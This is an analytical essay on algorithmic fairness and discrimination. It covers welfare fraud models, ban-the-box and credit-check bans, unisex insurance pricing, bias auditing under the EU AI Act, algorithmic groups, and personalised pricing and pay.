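Amsterdam set out to build a fairer system, Smart Check, for selecting welfare applications that needed a closer look before approval. In June 2025, Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw published a joint investigation of the project, for which the city had given them access to the model and its test results.

Smart Check used 15 features, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefit applications and number of registered addresses. The developers left out nationality, sex and age, and avoided postcodes because they were a likely proxy. They chose a model whose workings people can inspect and trained it on the results of past investigations.

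Tests on past cases nevertheless showed that the model wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch applicants. In response, the developers reweighted the training data, making some past cases count more than others. For example, an investigation of a foreign applicant that found nothing might count more than before. Reweighting removed most of the gap in the tests.

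In 2023 the city tried the corrected model on new applications. The bias had reversed, and the model now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It also flagged more applications than caseworkers did under the usual procedure, without being noticeably more accurate. The city ended the project that November.

Reweighting may still work despite the reversal. The new applicants may have differed from the people in the old files, and Wachter and colleagues had warned that equal error rates in training data may not last when the population changes. Chance may also have contributed. Ferrara shows that comparisons of small groups often flag differences that are only noise, while fixed thresholds miss real differences between large groups. If a model wrongly flags 30% of the innocent people in a group on average, a pilot with 20 of them could easily show a rate anywhere from 10% to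 50%.

The city's decision to stop is easier to defend, because Smart Check was not sparing many people an investigation. A model that did so might still be worth correcting even if its errors fell unevenly. Amsterdam's Participation Council, which represents benefit recipients, had opposed the project because it objected to treating applicants as potential suspects. Better error rates would not have resolved that objection.

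Britain's Department for Work and Pensions uses a model to flag requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. An internal analysis from February 2024, which The Guardian reported on that December, found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. It did not cover ethnicity, sex or religion, so it did not show whether the model treated people equally on those grounds. The department kept using the model, arguing that a human always makes the final decision.

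### How selective checks distort the data

An agency's checks also produce the data for its next model. Imagine two groups, A and B, each with 10,000 benefit recipients, 5% of whom misuse the benefit. The agency can make 1,000 visits a year. Out of habit, it makes 800 in B and 200 in A, choosing people at random within each group. It finds 40 cases of misuse in B and 10 in A.

If the agency treats everyone it has not caught as honest, it will record misuse by 0.4% of B and 0.1% of A. A model trained on these records will rate B as four times as risky as A, although the true rates are equal. If the agency then makes all 1,000 visits in B, it will find about 50 cases there and none in A. The next year's records will seem to confirm that only B needs checking. Algorithm Audit described a similar magnifying-glass effect at DUO, where heavy checking of students with a non-European background largely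 explained why DUO found so much misuse among them.

The agency could train the model on only the people it has visited. That works in this example, where visits found misuse in 5% of cases in both groups, but only because the agency chose people at random within each group. If it had visited people in A only after a tip-off and found misuse in half of the 200 cases, the model would estimate that A's recipients are ten times as likely to cheat as B's. The distortion can therefore harm either group, depending on how the agency selected people and what it did with the cases it never examined.

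Random checks avoid the problem, but the agency would need to visit about 4,000 people in each group to tell a misuse rate of 5% from one of 6% with reasonable confidence. Most of those visits would disturb people who had given no reason for suspicion, though the burden would fall equally on both groups.

A lender has the same gap in its data about the applicants it refuses. Wachter and colleagues note that approving some applicants at random would often be the only way to get this data, and that banks are unlikely to do it. Under the assumed figures, 200 random loans to high-risk applicants would cost the hypothetical lender about €40,000.

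## When keeping data out works against equal treatment

Data protection law stops organisations from holding certain facts about people, and legislators have forbidden employers and insurers to use others, often to prevent discrimination. Such restrictions can have the opposite effect, because an organisation that lacks a fact about someone may guess it from the groups that person belongs to, and one that doesn't know its applicants' ethnicity can't check whether it treats ethnic groups alike.

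### What a lender does without its score

Suppose a law forbids the invented lender to use its score but allows it to use postcodes. As in the postcode example, 80% of B and 20% of A live in the north of the city. Each group has the same mix of low-risk and high-risk applicants in both districts, so 18% of applicants would default in the north and 12% in the south. Unable to use the score, the lender refuses everyone in the north.

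| | Using the score | Refusing the north |
|---|---:|---:|
| Approved from A | 4,000 (80%) | 4,000 (80%) |
| Approved from B | 2,000 (40%) | 1,000 (20%) |
| Defaults among approved borrowers | 300 of 6,000 (5%) | 600 of 5,000 (12%) |
| Creditworthy applicants refused in A | 700 | 900 |
| Creditworthy applicants refused in B | 2,100 | 3,200 |

All 1,600 low-risk members of B who live in the north lose their loans, as do 800 low-risk members of A. In their place, 1,400 high-risk applicants in the south get loans, 800 from A and 600 from B. The ban therefore helps some people who were refused because of their score, including members of B. But two thirds of those who lose a loan are members of B with good records, because the lender can no longer distinguish them from their neighbours.

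With the earlier figures, the lender would also lose €100,000 on loans in the south under the fallback. To break even, it would have to earn about €123 instead of €100 on each repaid loan. B's applicants could challenge the postcode rule as indirect discrimination, but the obvious less harmful alternative would be the score, which the law now forbids.

All this depends on postcode being the best information the lender has left. If the lender could ask for payslips instead, B might lose much less, or nothing.

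### Questions about criminal records

Many American job application forms have a box to tick for applicants with a criminal conviction. "Ban the box" laws forbid employers to ask about convictions on the form, and by 2021 about 37 states and 150 cities and counties had adopted such laws. Employers may still check an applicant's record later, in New Jersey after a first interview and in New York City after a conditional job offer. Supporters hope that an employer who has met the applicant will judge the conviction more fairly. They also expect the laws to help Black men, who are more likely to have a record.

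Agan and Starr (2018), in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, studied laws that bar employers from asking about criminal records on job applications. They sent about 15,000 online applications from fictitious young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City before and after the laws took effect, varying whether the applicant had a distinctly Black or white name and whether he had a felony conviction. Some employers had never asked about convictions, so they could separate the effect of the laws from other changes over the same period. Employers that asked were 63% more likely to call back a man without a conviction than one with a conviction. Before the ban, white applicants to these employers got 7% more callbacks than similar Black applicants. The ban increased the gap to 43%.

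*The unintended consequences of "ban the box"* (Doleac and Hansen, 2018) summarises who gained and who lost in this experiment. After the ban, employers called Black men at a rate between the earlier rates for those with and without convictions, so Black men with a record gained and those without one lost. White men with a record gained most, apparently because employers assumed that white applicants had no record.

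The employers also guessed badly about who had a criminal record. Some of the fictitious men had a high school diploma and others had a GED, an equivalency certificate. Having a GED predicts a criminal record much better than race does, according to J-PAL's *Examining Employer Race-based Discrimination Before and After Ban the Box*, but it made no difference to the calls. Agan and Starr thought that employers relied on exaggerated impressions of how conviction rates differ by race. The employers were therefore less accurate than the invented lender, whose figures for each district are correct.

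Fictitious applicants can't be hired, so Doleac and Hansen looked at actual employment. They used a national survey covering 2004 to 2014 and differences in when places adopted the laws. Among Black men aged 25 to 34 without a college degree, the laws lowered the share with jobs by 3.4 percentage points, or 5.1%. Older Black men without a degree became more likely to work. This suggests that employers were avoiding the group most likely to have been in prison recently, rather than Black workers in general.

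Later studies cast doubt on the employment result. *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box* corrected errors in how Doleac and Hansen had recorded the laws. The effect remained in the survey they had used but disappeared in a much larger one. Kaestner and Wang (2024), in *Ban-the-Box Laws*, extended the analysis to 2019, when many more laws covered private employers. They found that young Black men's employment fell by three to four points up to 2014 and rose by two points after that, with no statistically significant effect over the whole period. The early fall came from laws that covered only state government jobs, and Kaestner and Wang considered an effect of that size implausible. They also pointed to weak enforcement. In 2016, 21% of businesses in the Minneapolis area still had the question on their forms.

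The experiment is good evidence that some employers use race as a proxy when they can't see criminal records, but it is doubtful whether enough of them do so to lower Black men's employment overall. An average effect near zero could still hide a loss for Black men without a record and a gain for those with one. Survey data that don't include convictions can't separate these two effects.

### Bans on employers' credit checks

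American employers may also look at applicants' credit reports, unless their state forbids it. Bartik and Nelson (2025), in *Deleting a Signal*, found that such bans lowered the job-finding rate of Black job-seekers by 3 percentage points. Among Black workers who found jobs, the bans raised the rate of involuntary departures by 4 points, perhaps because employers made worse matches.

This may seem surprising, since Black Americans have worse credit reports on average. Bartik and Nelson explain that the effect depends on how precise a piece of information is compared with the employer's other information about the same group. In an extreme example, an employer interviews 100 candidates from each of two groups and hires anyone who seems at least 80% likely to be reliable. In group A, 70 candidates are reliable, and the interviewers recognise all of them. In group B, 60 are reliable, but the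 interviewers learn nothing from talking to the group's candidates. Fifty of group B's candidates have a clean credit report, and 45 of these are reliable.

With the reports, the employer hires 70 people from A and 50 from B. If the reports are banned, it still hires 70 from A but nobody from B, because every candidate in B looks 60% likely to be reliable. B loses from the ban even if far more of A's candidates have clean reports. In practice, the accuracy of employers' other screening tools differs less between groups than in this example, though Bartik and Nelson estimated that the random error in those tools varies about 60% more for Black candidates than for white ones.

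Other research found that the bans help the people they are meant for. Friedberg, Hynes and Pattison (2021), in *Who Benefits from Bans on Employers’ Credit Checks?*, studied unemployed people who had recently had trouble meeting their expenses. The bans raised their job-finding rate by about 28%, and those who found jobs kept them longer. The effect on other job-seekers was small and statistically insignificant, but the study could not rule out harm to them. A 2017 version of the paper also found no significant effect on minorities overall. That is hard to reconcile with Bartik and Nelson's result, although an insignificant effect doesn't prove there was none.

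*"No More Credit Score" Employer Credit Check Bans and Signal Substitution*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Boston study, found that after bans on employer credit checks, employment rose in the neighbourhoods with the lowest credit scores. But employers started asking for more education and experience, and Black workers did relatively worse on net. Employers may also create fewer jobs. In *The Unintended Consequences of Employer Credit Check Bans for Labor Markets*, Cortes, Glover and Tasci (2022) estimated that vacancies fell by 5.5% in the occupations the bans covered, and by more in counties where many people had poor credit. People with bad credit reports probably gain from a ban, but a minority group in which bad reports are common does not necessarily gain as a whole.

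### Equal insurance prices for men and women

The American bans remove facts that correlate with race, whereas in *Test-Achats* (C-236/09) the EU's Court of Justice ruled out the use of a protected ground itself, sex. A 2004 directive required equal treatment of men and women in access to goods and services, but an exemption let insurers take sex into account. Pinsent Masons' *Test-Achats* explains that a Belgian consumer organisation and two individuals challenged a national law that allowed this in life insurance. The Court held that the exemption was incompatible with equal treatment and invalid from 21 December 2012, which gave insurers 21 months to adapt.

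Lima Rego (2014), in *Statistics as a basis for discrimination in the insurance business*, describes the ruling as a sharp turn from the traditional view that insurers may use almost any criterion that actuarial science supports. The ruling applied even though young men have more expensive accidents than young women.

In Britain, where the ruling then applied, premiums moved in the expected direction. Insurance Age's *Young women drivers impacted by EU gender directive* (2013) reported that, on one price index, premiums rose 16.4% for women aged 17 to 20 between September and December 2012 and fell 10.7% for men of the same age. Canadian Underwriter's *Young female drivers in U.K. saw premiums rise 22%* (2013) reported a 22.1% rise, or £231, for women aged 17 to 19. The comparison site Uswitch (2013) reported a 50% increase for newly qualified young women and said men of 17 and 18 still paid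 the most. These are early figures for different age groups, mostly from companies that compare or analyse prices, so they are better evidence of the direction of the change than of its size. Newcastle University (2016) considered the British evidence limited and noted that the Court had not told insurers to raise women's premiums instead of lowering men's.

But lowering men's premiums to the women's level would have been costly. If an insurer has equal numbers of young men and young women, and the men cost it €1,500 a year on average and the women €900, a single price has to be about €1,200 to cover its costs. At €900, it would lose an average of €300 per customer.

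The women who pay more have not been misjudged as B's low-risk applicants were. They lost a discount that was based on how other women drove, and that went to careless young women but not to careful young men. But a single price is no more individual than separate ones, because it is based on the average of both sexes. A more individual price requires data on how each person drives, and an insurer that may not use sex has more reason to want that data. The General Motors case showed what drivers may give up when insurers get it.

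### When withholding data helps

Marking exams by number withholds the student's name, but the examiner still has the script, which is the best evidence of what the student knows. Withholding a fact is safest when the fact adds little to the remaining evidence, and most useful when decision-makers would otherwise give it too much weight. Withholding may also be justified when the aim is to help the people the fact applies to. For example, someone who wants indebted people to find work can cite the 28% increase, regardless of the effect on other groups.

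A ban can also help by putting everyone in one pool, provided nobody can sort people by other means. If the invented lender had neither scores nor postcodes, it would face an average default rate of 15%. It could approve every applicant in both groups if it earned about €159 on each repaid loan. But low-risk applicants would be paying for the others' defaults, and they would leave as soon as another lender could identify them. Unisex car insurance is more stable because drivers have to be insured and the rule binds every insurer.

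A defender of separate spheres such as van den Hoven could accept the lending example from the evidence on bans, because a score based on income and past repayments uses facts that belong in a loan decision. The idea of informational injustice would exclude the applicant's pharmacy records, but a lender could still rely on the score without them.

Criminal records are a harder case. A conviction that keeps someone out of work long after the sentence has ended is close to what Walzer's blocked exchanges are meant to prevent. By that standard, banning the box did some good, because men with records got more calls from employers. The harm came from employers using race to guess who had a record, which US law forbids even when statistics support the guess. The defender can therefore ask the authorities to enforce that law instead of bringing back the box. But as Agan and Starr (2016) acknowledged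 in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Statistical Discrimination*, such prohibitions are "famously difficult to enforce".

Until someone enforces them, a Black man without a record bears part of the burden of a boundary that protects other people. He has a strong claim to another way to show that the guess about him is wrong. Doleac and Hansen cite a 2015 study by Abigail Wozniak, who found that Black employment rose by 7% to 30% when employers required drug tests. Men who didn't use drugs could then prove it to employers who would otherwise have judged them by race. But a drug test is intrusive, and a work sample or a reference would fit better with separate spheres because it concerns the job.

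### Testing without knowing who belongs to which group

Missing data can also hide discrimination. The invented lender approves 80% of A and 40% of B, but if it has never recorded who belongs to which group, it can see only that it approves 60% of applicants. There are several ways to work around this, and each introduces its own errors.

The lender could email all 10,000 applicants a voluntary survey after its decisions, asking for their ethnicity. Suppose half of A's applicants answer, whatever the outcome. In B, half of those with a loan answer, but only a fifth of those without one. The lender then hears from 1,000 approved and 600 refused members of B, and puts B's approval rate at 62.5% instead of 40%. The gap between the groups appears to be 17.5 percentage points instead of 40. The error arises because B's response rate depends on the outcome. If a fifth of B had answered regardless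 of the outcome, the estimate would still have been about 40%.

Asking before the decision avoids this bias, but applicants may then suspect that their answer will affect the result. Small samples are a separate problem. The smallest disparity a test can detect depends on the size of the group, and Ferrara calls the range below it a "no-power zone". Finding no significant gap in a small group is therefore very weak evidence that none exists.

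**Estimates from name and address.** In the United States, auditors often use Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding to estimate which group a person belongs to. It starts with how common the person's surname is in each group, then updates the estimate with the make-up of their neighbourhood. Suppose an applicant's surname is three times as common in B as in A, and she lives in the north, where members of B are four times as likely to live as members of A. Since the groups are equally large, the odds that she belongs to B are 3 × 4, or 12 to 1, a probability of about 92%. The calculation assumes that surname and address are unrelated within each group, and it will often be wrong about people who took a spouse's name.

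An auditor who assigns everyone to their most likely group can find a gap that is much too large, as in the postcode example. Weighting each person by the probability of belonging to each group avoids this, but may make the estimated gap too small. If the lender uses its score and the auditor knows only each applicant's district, she will see that it approves 48% of applicants in the north and 72% in the south. She counts each northern applicant as 0.8 of a member of B and 0.2 of a member of A, and does the reverse for the south. B's estimated approval rate is then 0.8 × 48% + 0.2 × 72%, or 52.8%, and A's is 67.2%. The estimated gap is 14.4 points, while the real gap is 40, because each group's estimate includes people from the other group.

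She can undo the mixing if she assumes that approval depends on group but not on district. Let *a* and *b* be the approval rates in A and B:

- in the north, 0.2*a* + 0.8*b* = 48%;
- in the south, 0.8*a* + 0.2*b* = 72%.

The solution is *a* = 80% and *b* = 40%, which is correct. But if the lender had refused everyone in the north and approved everyone in the south, the same method would give approval rates of 133% for A and −33% for B. These rates are impossible, so we can tell that the assumption is false. In a less extreme case, the result would be wrong but look plausible.

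A trusted third party, such as a statistics office, can match the lender's decisions with a register it already holds and return only totals, so the lender never learns anyone's origin. Statistics Netherlands did this in the student grants case. But a register may record country of birth and not ethnicity, and under the Dutch definition the grandchildren of immigrants count as being of Dutch origin. The lender also has to send the office a list of the people it refused, which creates another file that could leak.

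With **encrypted computation**, nobody needs to hold applicants' answers about group membership in readable form. In one simple version, each applicant's phone records a 1 for members of B or a 0 for members of A, then splits that digit into two random-looking numbers. For a member of B, the phone might send 41,207 to the lender and 58,794 to an equality body. These add up to 100,001, and keeping only the last five digits gives 1. Neither number reveals anything on its own. The lender tells the equality body which 6,000 people it approved, each of them adds up its own numbers for those people, and they combine the two totals. The last five digits of the result are 02000, so 2,000 of the approved applicants belong to B.

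The method keeps the answers secret but can't make them honest or complete, so the errors of a voluntary survey remain. Totals may also reveal individual answers. If the lender asks for the total for 6,000 people and then for 5,999 of them, the difference reveals the ethnicity of the person left out. The equality body has to refuse such requests or add random noise to the totals, which makes the counts for small groups less accurate. It must also not collude with the lender.

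### The European rule on sensitive data for testing

A lender in the EU may test for disparities by sex or age under the ordinary data protection rules. To test for disparities by ethnicity or religion, it needs an exception to the prohibition on processing sensitive data. Estimating ethnicity from surnames is unlikely to avoid the prohibition, because the Court of Justice held in the Meta case that information can be sensitive even if it is incorrect.

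The AI Act of 2024 created an exception in Article 10(5). It allowed the provider of a high-risk system, broadly the company that develops it, to process sensitive data where this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The provider had to meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
- Technical measures limit re-use of the data and protect them, for example through pseudonyms.
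- Only authorised people have access, under documented controls and a duty of confidentiality.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends.
- Its records explain why it needed sensitive data and why other data would not do.

A lender that buys its model from another company is a "deployer", and Article 10(5) did not cover deployers. But the lender chooses the cut-off and knows its applicants, so it may produce a disparity that the provider never sees. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a new Article 4a, which would cover deployers, extend to all other AI systems and models, and lower the standard from "strictly necessary" to "necessary".

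The data protection authorities supported the extension in principle but objected to the Commission's drafting of it. In *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor called for restoring the strict standard. Outside high-risk systems, they wanted to limit the exception to cases where the risk from bias is "sufficiently serious". They also asked for examples and for clarity on whether organisations are required to test for bias or only permitted to do so.

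Parliament adopted the amended law in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The final text, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), entered into force on 27 July. Article 4a now replaces Article 10(5) and keeps the six conditions. The recitals give the example of scoring tools for permits and licences, which can keep some groups from using public services. They also provide for the exception to apply before the duties for high-risk systems begin, so that providers can prepare.

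The authorities got much of what they wanted. Everyone must again show that using sensitive data is strictly necessary, and Article 4a, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces in full, states that the wider permission creates no obligation to test for bias. But there is no separate requirement that the bias be serious. For deployers and for systems that are not high-risk, it only has to be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. That could cover quite minor disparities, although strict necessity will be harder to show for those.

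Some of the safeguards also make testing harder. The ban on access by other parties protects applicants from careless auditors, but it may also stop a lender that has collected ethnicity data from sharing it with an independent auditor. The ban is less of an obstacle when a statistics office already holds the data and returns only totals. The duty to delete the data makes it harder to retest a system, which matters because a correction that works on old cases may fail on new ones, as Amsterdam's Smart Check showed.

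Article 4a also covers only AI. In a case like the Dutch student grants, an agency that wanted to examine only how its staff picked students from the list could not rely on it. Latvia raised a related objection to the separate proposal to amend the GDPR, in comments in the Council of the European Union's *Consultation on Omnibus VII (GDPR/P2B/ePrivacy) Digital rules* (2026). It argued that exceptions for a single technology undermine the principle that data protection law treats technologies alike.

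### For and against collecting the data

The main argument for collecting the data is that nobody can correct a disparity they can't see. A refused applicant knows only her own case, so she can't see the disparity either. In their joint opinion, the EDPB and EDPS accepted that poor testing may put more people at risk than thorough testing would, because a biased system affects everyone it is used on.

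However, the applicants who supply the data run most of the risk, while later applicants get much of the benefit. A lender could use the data to decide whom to attract or avoid, a thief could publish it, and a future government could demand it. The population register that helped the Nazis find Dutch Jews was not set up for that purpose. If an organisation measures a gap and does nothing about it, the applicants who supplied the data have taken the risk for no benefit.

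Organisations that represent minorities disagree about whether to collect data on ethnicity. The European Network Against Racism has long called for more data on equality, with safeguards such as voluntary answers and self-identification. The Central Council of German Sinti and Roma has opposed ethnic data collection because Nazi officials used racial registration to prepare the persecution and murder of Sinti and Roma. In France, SOS Racisme campaigned against ethnic statistics in 2007, while CRAN, a federation of Black associations, argued for them. Black organisations in Germany designed and ran their own survey of Black people's experiences, the Afrozensus, in 2020.

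Much of the opposition to collecting ethnic data concerns permanent records and categories that officials impose. Encrypted counts based on people's own answers would address much of it, and seem preferable to a lender's file of names and ethnic labels when totals are enough. But a lender needs more than totals to retrain its model, and some people fear being counted at all, which no method can change. They should be free not to answer. If they are also the people the lender refuses most often, their missing answers will make its decisions look fairer than they are.

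## Groups the law does not name, and prices and pay set for one person

An auditor who tests for equal treatment compares groups that somebody has already named, such as women and men, but software can find patterns in personal data without such names. Suppose the invented lender finds that people who apply after midnight on an old phone default unusually often, and refuses them all. Those applicants may come from A and B in equal numbers and include as many women as men. No statute lists users of old phones as a protected group, and most of those refused will never learn that the lender put them in a group.

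The EU's equality directives contain closed lists of protected grounds, and the Court of Justice has refused to extend them by analogy. It held in *Chacón Navas* (2006) that sickness as such is not a protected ground, and in *Kaltoft* (2014) that obesity is not one either. A lasting impairment resulting from obesity may, however, count as a disability. The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights has an open list, but it mainly binds public authorities.

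### Artificial immutability

The legal scholar Sandra Wachter argues in *The Theory of Artificial Immutability* (2022) that the law should protect such "algorithmic groups" anyway. She accepts that existing doctrine does not cover them, and proposes a new account of the harm they suffer. In outline, the argument is:

1. Equality law protects traits such as ethnicity partly because people cannot change them, and so cannot escape worse treatment by their own efforts.
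2. In practice, people cannot leave the groups into which a model sorts them either.
3. Membership of such a group can keep someone from an important goal, such as a job or a loan.
4. So equality law should protect these groups too.

Wachter gives five sources for the immutability in the second premise: opacity; vagueness; instability; involuntariness and invisibility; and the lack of a social concept. At the invented lender, an applicant may not know that a model sorted her, or may hear only that her "digital behaviour" counted against her, which is too vague to act on. If the lender retrains the model every month, a new phone that would have helped her application may no longer do so by the time she buys it. The model may use signals that she neither notices nor controls, such as how her finger moves across the screen. It may also combine hundreds of features into a group that has no name.

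The argument depends heavily on the third premise. For example, a music service may put a listener in a cluster that nobody can describe and play her more jazz. She cannot see, understand or leave the cluster, but it would be strange to call this discrimination, because nothing important is at stake. The theory therefore needs an account of which goals are important. It is easy to agree that loans, jobs and housing are, but harder to agree whether the price of a taxi ride is.

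Refusing people loans because their phones are old is harmful, and the theory explains only part of what is wrong with it. If the lender announced that it refuses anyone whose phone is more than five years old, the rule would be clear and applicants could leave the group by buying a newer phone, so the group would no longer be artificially immutable. But an applicant who cannot afford a newer phone would gain nothing from the announcement, because she objected to being refused for being poor at least as much as to not knowing the rule.

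The theory may also cover too much. A hospital's model that ranks patients for urgent scans creates groups that no patient can understand or leave, and patients at the bottom wait longer for something important. But if the ranking accurately puts the sickest first, those who wait longer have hardly suffered discrimination. A defender could reasonably reply that the hospital only has to justify its ranking, as in a case of indirect discrimination, and can easily do so. The theory then becomes a demand that organisations justify any model with serious consequences. Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt have already proposed a right to reasonable inferences, which would require much the same justification without describing the wrong as discrimination.

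Unstable membership is also a doubtful reason to protect a group. It makes planning harder, but someone who is in a disfavoured group for only a month avoids the lasting disadvantage that led legislators to protect ethnicity and sex. As in Hinsch's account, the case for protection is stronger when many lenders buy the same score.

### Poverty, group privacy and unequal power over data

A legislature could instead add grounds to the list. France has prohibited discrimination based on place of residence since 2014 and on vulnerability due to economic situation since 2016. Quebec's human rights charter prohibits discrimination based on "social condition". Such grounds would help the residents of a poor street, and perhaps the users of old phones. Poverty also resembles the traditional grounds, because the poor are a recognisable group that others look down on, and their disadvantages in housing,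 credit and work reinforce one another.

Any price excludes people who cannot pay it, and a responsible lender has to look at income. A ban on discrimination against the poor would therefore need much wider exceptions than a ban on ethnic discrimination, and most disputes would be about those exceptions. The ban would also not protect a well-paid nurse whose shifts lead her to apply for a loan at midnight, if the lender counts the hour against her.

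*Group Privacy* (2017), a collection edited by Linnet Taylor, Luciano Floridi and Bart van der Sloot, examines whether groups themselves need protection. Data protection law gives rights to identifiable individuals, but a profiler is often interested only in a type of person. Floridi compared most of us to sardines, and the profiler to a fisherman who is after the shoal. The idea of protecting groups works well where a group already exists and its members share a danger. For example, phone records without names can reveal where members of a persecuted minority are gathering, which threatens all of them even if no one can identify any of them.

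It works less well for the midnight applicants, who have never met and had nothing in common until the lender sorted them. If the group has a right, somebody must exercise it for them, and the group's membership may change whenever the lender updates the model. A regulator could do this, but it would then be enforcing a rule about profiling, which does not require the group to have rights.

Salomé Viljoen's *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021) focuses less on groups than on the relations that data create. It distinguishes the "vertical" relation between a person and the company that collects her data from the "horizontal" relations between people whom the company treats as alike. For example, if earlier borrowers with old phones defaulted, a lender can use their records to refuse a new applicant who also has an old phone. Consent can't settle whether this is acceptable, because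 the earlier borrowers and the applicant can each agree only to the use of their own data. Viljoen therefore wants democratic institutions to decide which uses of data serve the public. Her concern is how trading away personal data affects other people, while van den Hoven's "informational inequality" was about the weak position of the person making the trade.

This account explains well why individual control fails, but it is less helpful to a refused loan applicant who wants to know whether the lender wronged *her*. A majority could also approve a profile that burdens a minority, so democratic control would still need limits like those in discrimination law.

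Finally, one can argue that sorting people on grounds the law does not protect is ordinary commerce. Few people object when cinemas charge less on quiet evenings or railways charge less for early booking, though both sort customers by their habits. A lender with a foolish rule about phones will also lose good borrowers to its competitors. This argument is strong where people can see the terms and go elsewhere. It is harder to defend for personal prices, because a customer may not know what others pay, and the firm may charge her more because she cannot go elsewhere.

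### How a firm estimates one person's limit

A firm that wants to charge each customer the most she will pay can run an experiment, since a customer asked directly would have a reason to give a low figure. The firm shows different prices to thousands of customers at random, records who buys, and fits a model that predicts the chance of a sale from the price and the customer's data. It then picks the price with the highest expected profit for each new customer.

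Suppose an order costs the firm €10. One customer has a 60% chance of buying at €20 and a 50% chance at €25. The expected profit is 0.6 × €10, or €6, at the lower price and 0.5 × €15, or €7.50, at the higher one, so the firm shows her €25. Another customer usually compares prices, and has a 60% chance of buying at €20 but only a 30% chance at €25. The expected profit from him is €6 at the lower price and €4.50 at the higher one, so the firm shows him €20.

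An example with ten customers shows who gains. Three would pay up to €30, four up to €20 and three up to €12. With a single price, the firm does best at €20, where it sells to seven people. A customer's gain is the most she would pay minus the price.

| Policy | Price for the three with a €30 limit | Price for the four with a €20 limit | Price for the three with a €12 limit | Firm's profit | Customers' total gain |
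|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Single price | €20 | €20 | €20 (no sale) | €70 | €30 |
| Personal prices | €27 | €19 | €11 | €90 | €16 |
| Discount for the lowest limit only | €20 | €20 | €11 | €73 | €33 |

With personal prices, seven of the ten customers are €1 better off, including three who can now afford to buy. But the other three each pay €7 more, so customers as a whole lose. If the firm knew each customer's limit exactly, it would charge that amount (€30, €20 or €12), and every customer would buy but gain nothing from the purchase.

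### Whether personal prices help poorer buyers

Economists who defend personal prices point to people like the three with the lowest limit, whom a single price shuts out. Some evidence for this comes from pricing experiments that Jean-Pierre Dubé and Sanjog Misra ran at ZipRecruiter, a recruitment site whose customers are employers. Their paper, *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare*, estimates that personal prices would raise profit by 19% compared with the best single price and reduce customers' total gain by 23%, but that more than 60% of customers would pay less. This resembles the pattern in the table, where most customers gain a little and a few lose a lot.

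Competition may improve the result for buyers. Jacques-François Thisse and Xavier Vives showed in 1988 that when rival firms can each make personal offers, they may compete for every customer and lower prices for all of them. This requires customers to look at more than one offer.

Compared with a single price, the third policy in the table benefits the firm and the customers who get the discount, and it harms nobody. Dirk Bergemann, Benjamin Brooks and Stephen Morris proved in 2015 that the gains from charging different prices can go entirely to the buyers or entirely to the seller, depending on what the seller knows about its customers. But the seller usually chooses which data to collect, and it has little reason to choose data that helps the buyers.

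The most a person will pay also depends on more than wealth. *New York City's surveillance pricing ban bill and the FTC's draft policy* (2026) describes examples from a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) draft policy of August 2026. A food delivery company charges more to people whose data suggest that they cannot leave home, and a ride-hailing company raises the fare to a medical facility because the passenger seems to have an emergency. Greenberg Traurig's *FTC seeks public comment on proposed policy statement regarding personalized pricing* mentions a passenger who pays more because she does not have a rival's app on her phone. A poor woman with a sick child may well accept a higher fare than a rich man who could walk. Personal prices help poorer buyers only where they will pay less because their income is low, and the firm has no reason to restrict personal prices to such cases.

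### What price tests have found

In 2025 Consumer Reports and the Groundwork Collaborative, a US think tank, had more than 400 volunteers put the same groceries in their Instacart baskets at the same time. About three quarters of the items had more than one price, and some had five. The largest gap between prices for the same item was 23%. Instacart said it had varied prices at random without using personal data, and it ended its price tests that December.

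If so, these were not personal prices, and the shoppers who paid more did so by chance. But a firm that wanted to learn the most its customers would pay would begin with the same kind of test, and the volunteers could not tell from their screens which of the two they were seeing.

Other examples are single cases. An investigation cited by New York's city council found that the price of a television rose from $499.99 to $599.99 when the customer drove into the shop's car park. *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* (Smalley, 2026) describes a 2025 test of hotel websites by a San Francisco news outlet. Its reporter changed the browser's location and found that customers in Phoenix and the Midwest paid less than those in San Francisco for the same rooms in New York. The test shows that prices varied by region, but not that the websites had estimated the most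 each customer would pay.

A more convincing test would use pairs of accounts that differ in one fact, such as the age of the phone, and request prices at the same moment. It would also need pairs of identical accounts, to show how much prices vary anyway. Even then, testers would have to guess which facts matter. Smalley reports that many people suspect supermarkets, airlines and ride-hailing companies of widely using personal prices, but that public evidence is limited. In October 2026 the FTC ordered nine companies, including Uber, Walmart and Target, to explain how they use personal data to set prices and pay. Their answers may reveal practices that outside tests cannot detect.

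### Pay set trip by trip

A firm can use the same method to find the least that a worker will accept. Suppose a platform receives €20 per trip, and three drivers would each do one trip for at least €9, €12 and €15 respectively. If the platform has to offer them all the same pay, it keeps the most by offering €12, which two drivers accept, leaving it €16 in total. If it can offer each driver his own minimum, all three accept and it keeps €24. The driver with the highest minimum now gets work, but the one with the lowest is paid €3 less, and he may have accepted so little because a car payment is due. Veena Dubal, a law professor, calls such differences in pay "algorithmic wage discrimination".

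The best public evidence on ride-hailing comes from Britain. Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, analysed more than 1.5 million trips by 258 Uber drivers, who had used data protection law to get copies of their records. Until 2023, fares depended on time and distance, and Uber kept a fixed 25% of each fare. Under the "dynamic" system that followed, the passenger's fare and the driver's pay vary independently. The table gives pay adjusted for inflation, before deducting fuel, insurance and repairs.

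| | Year before | Year after |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pay per hour, including time spent waiting | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Pay per hour on the way to or carrying passengers | £37.01 | £35.91 |

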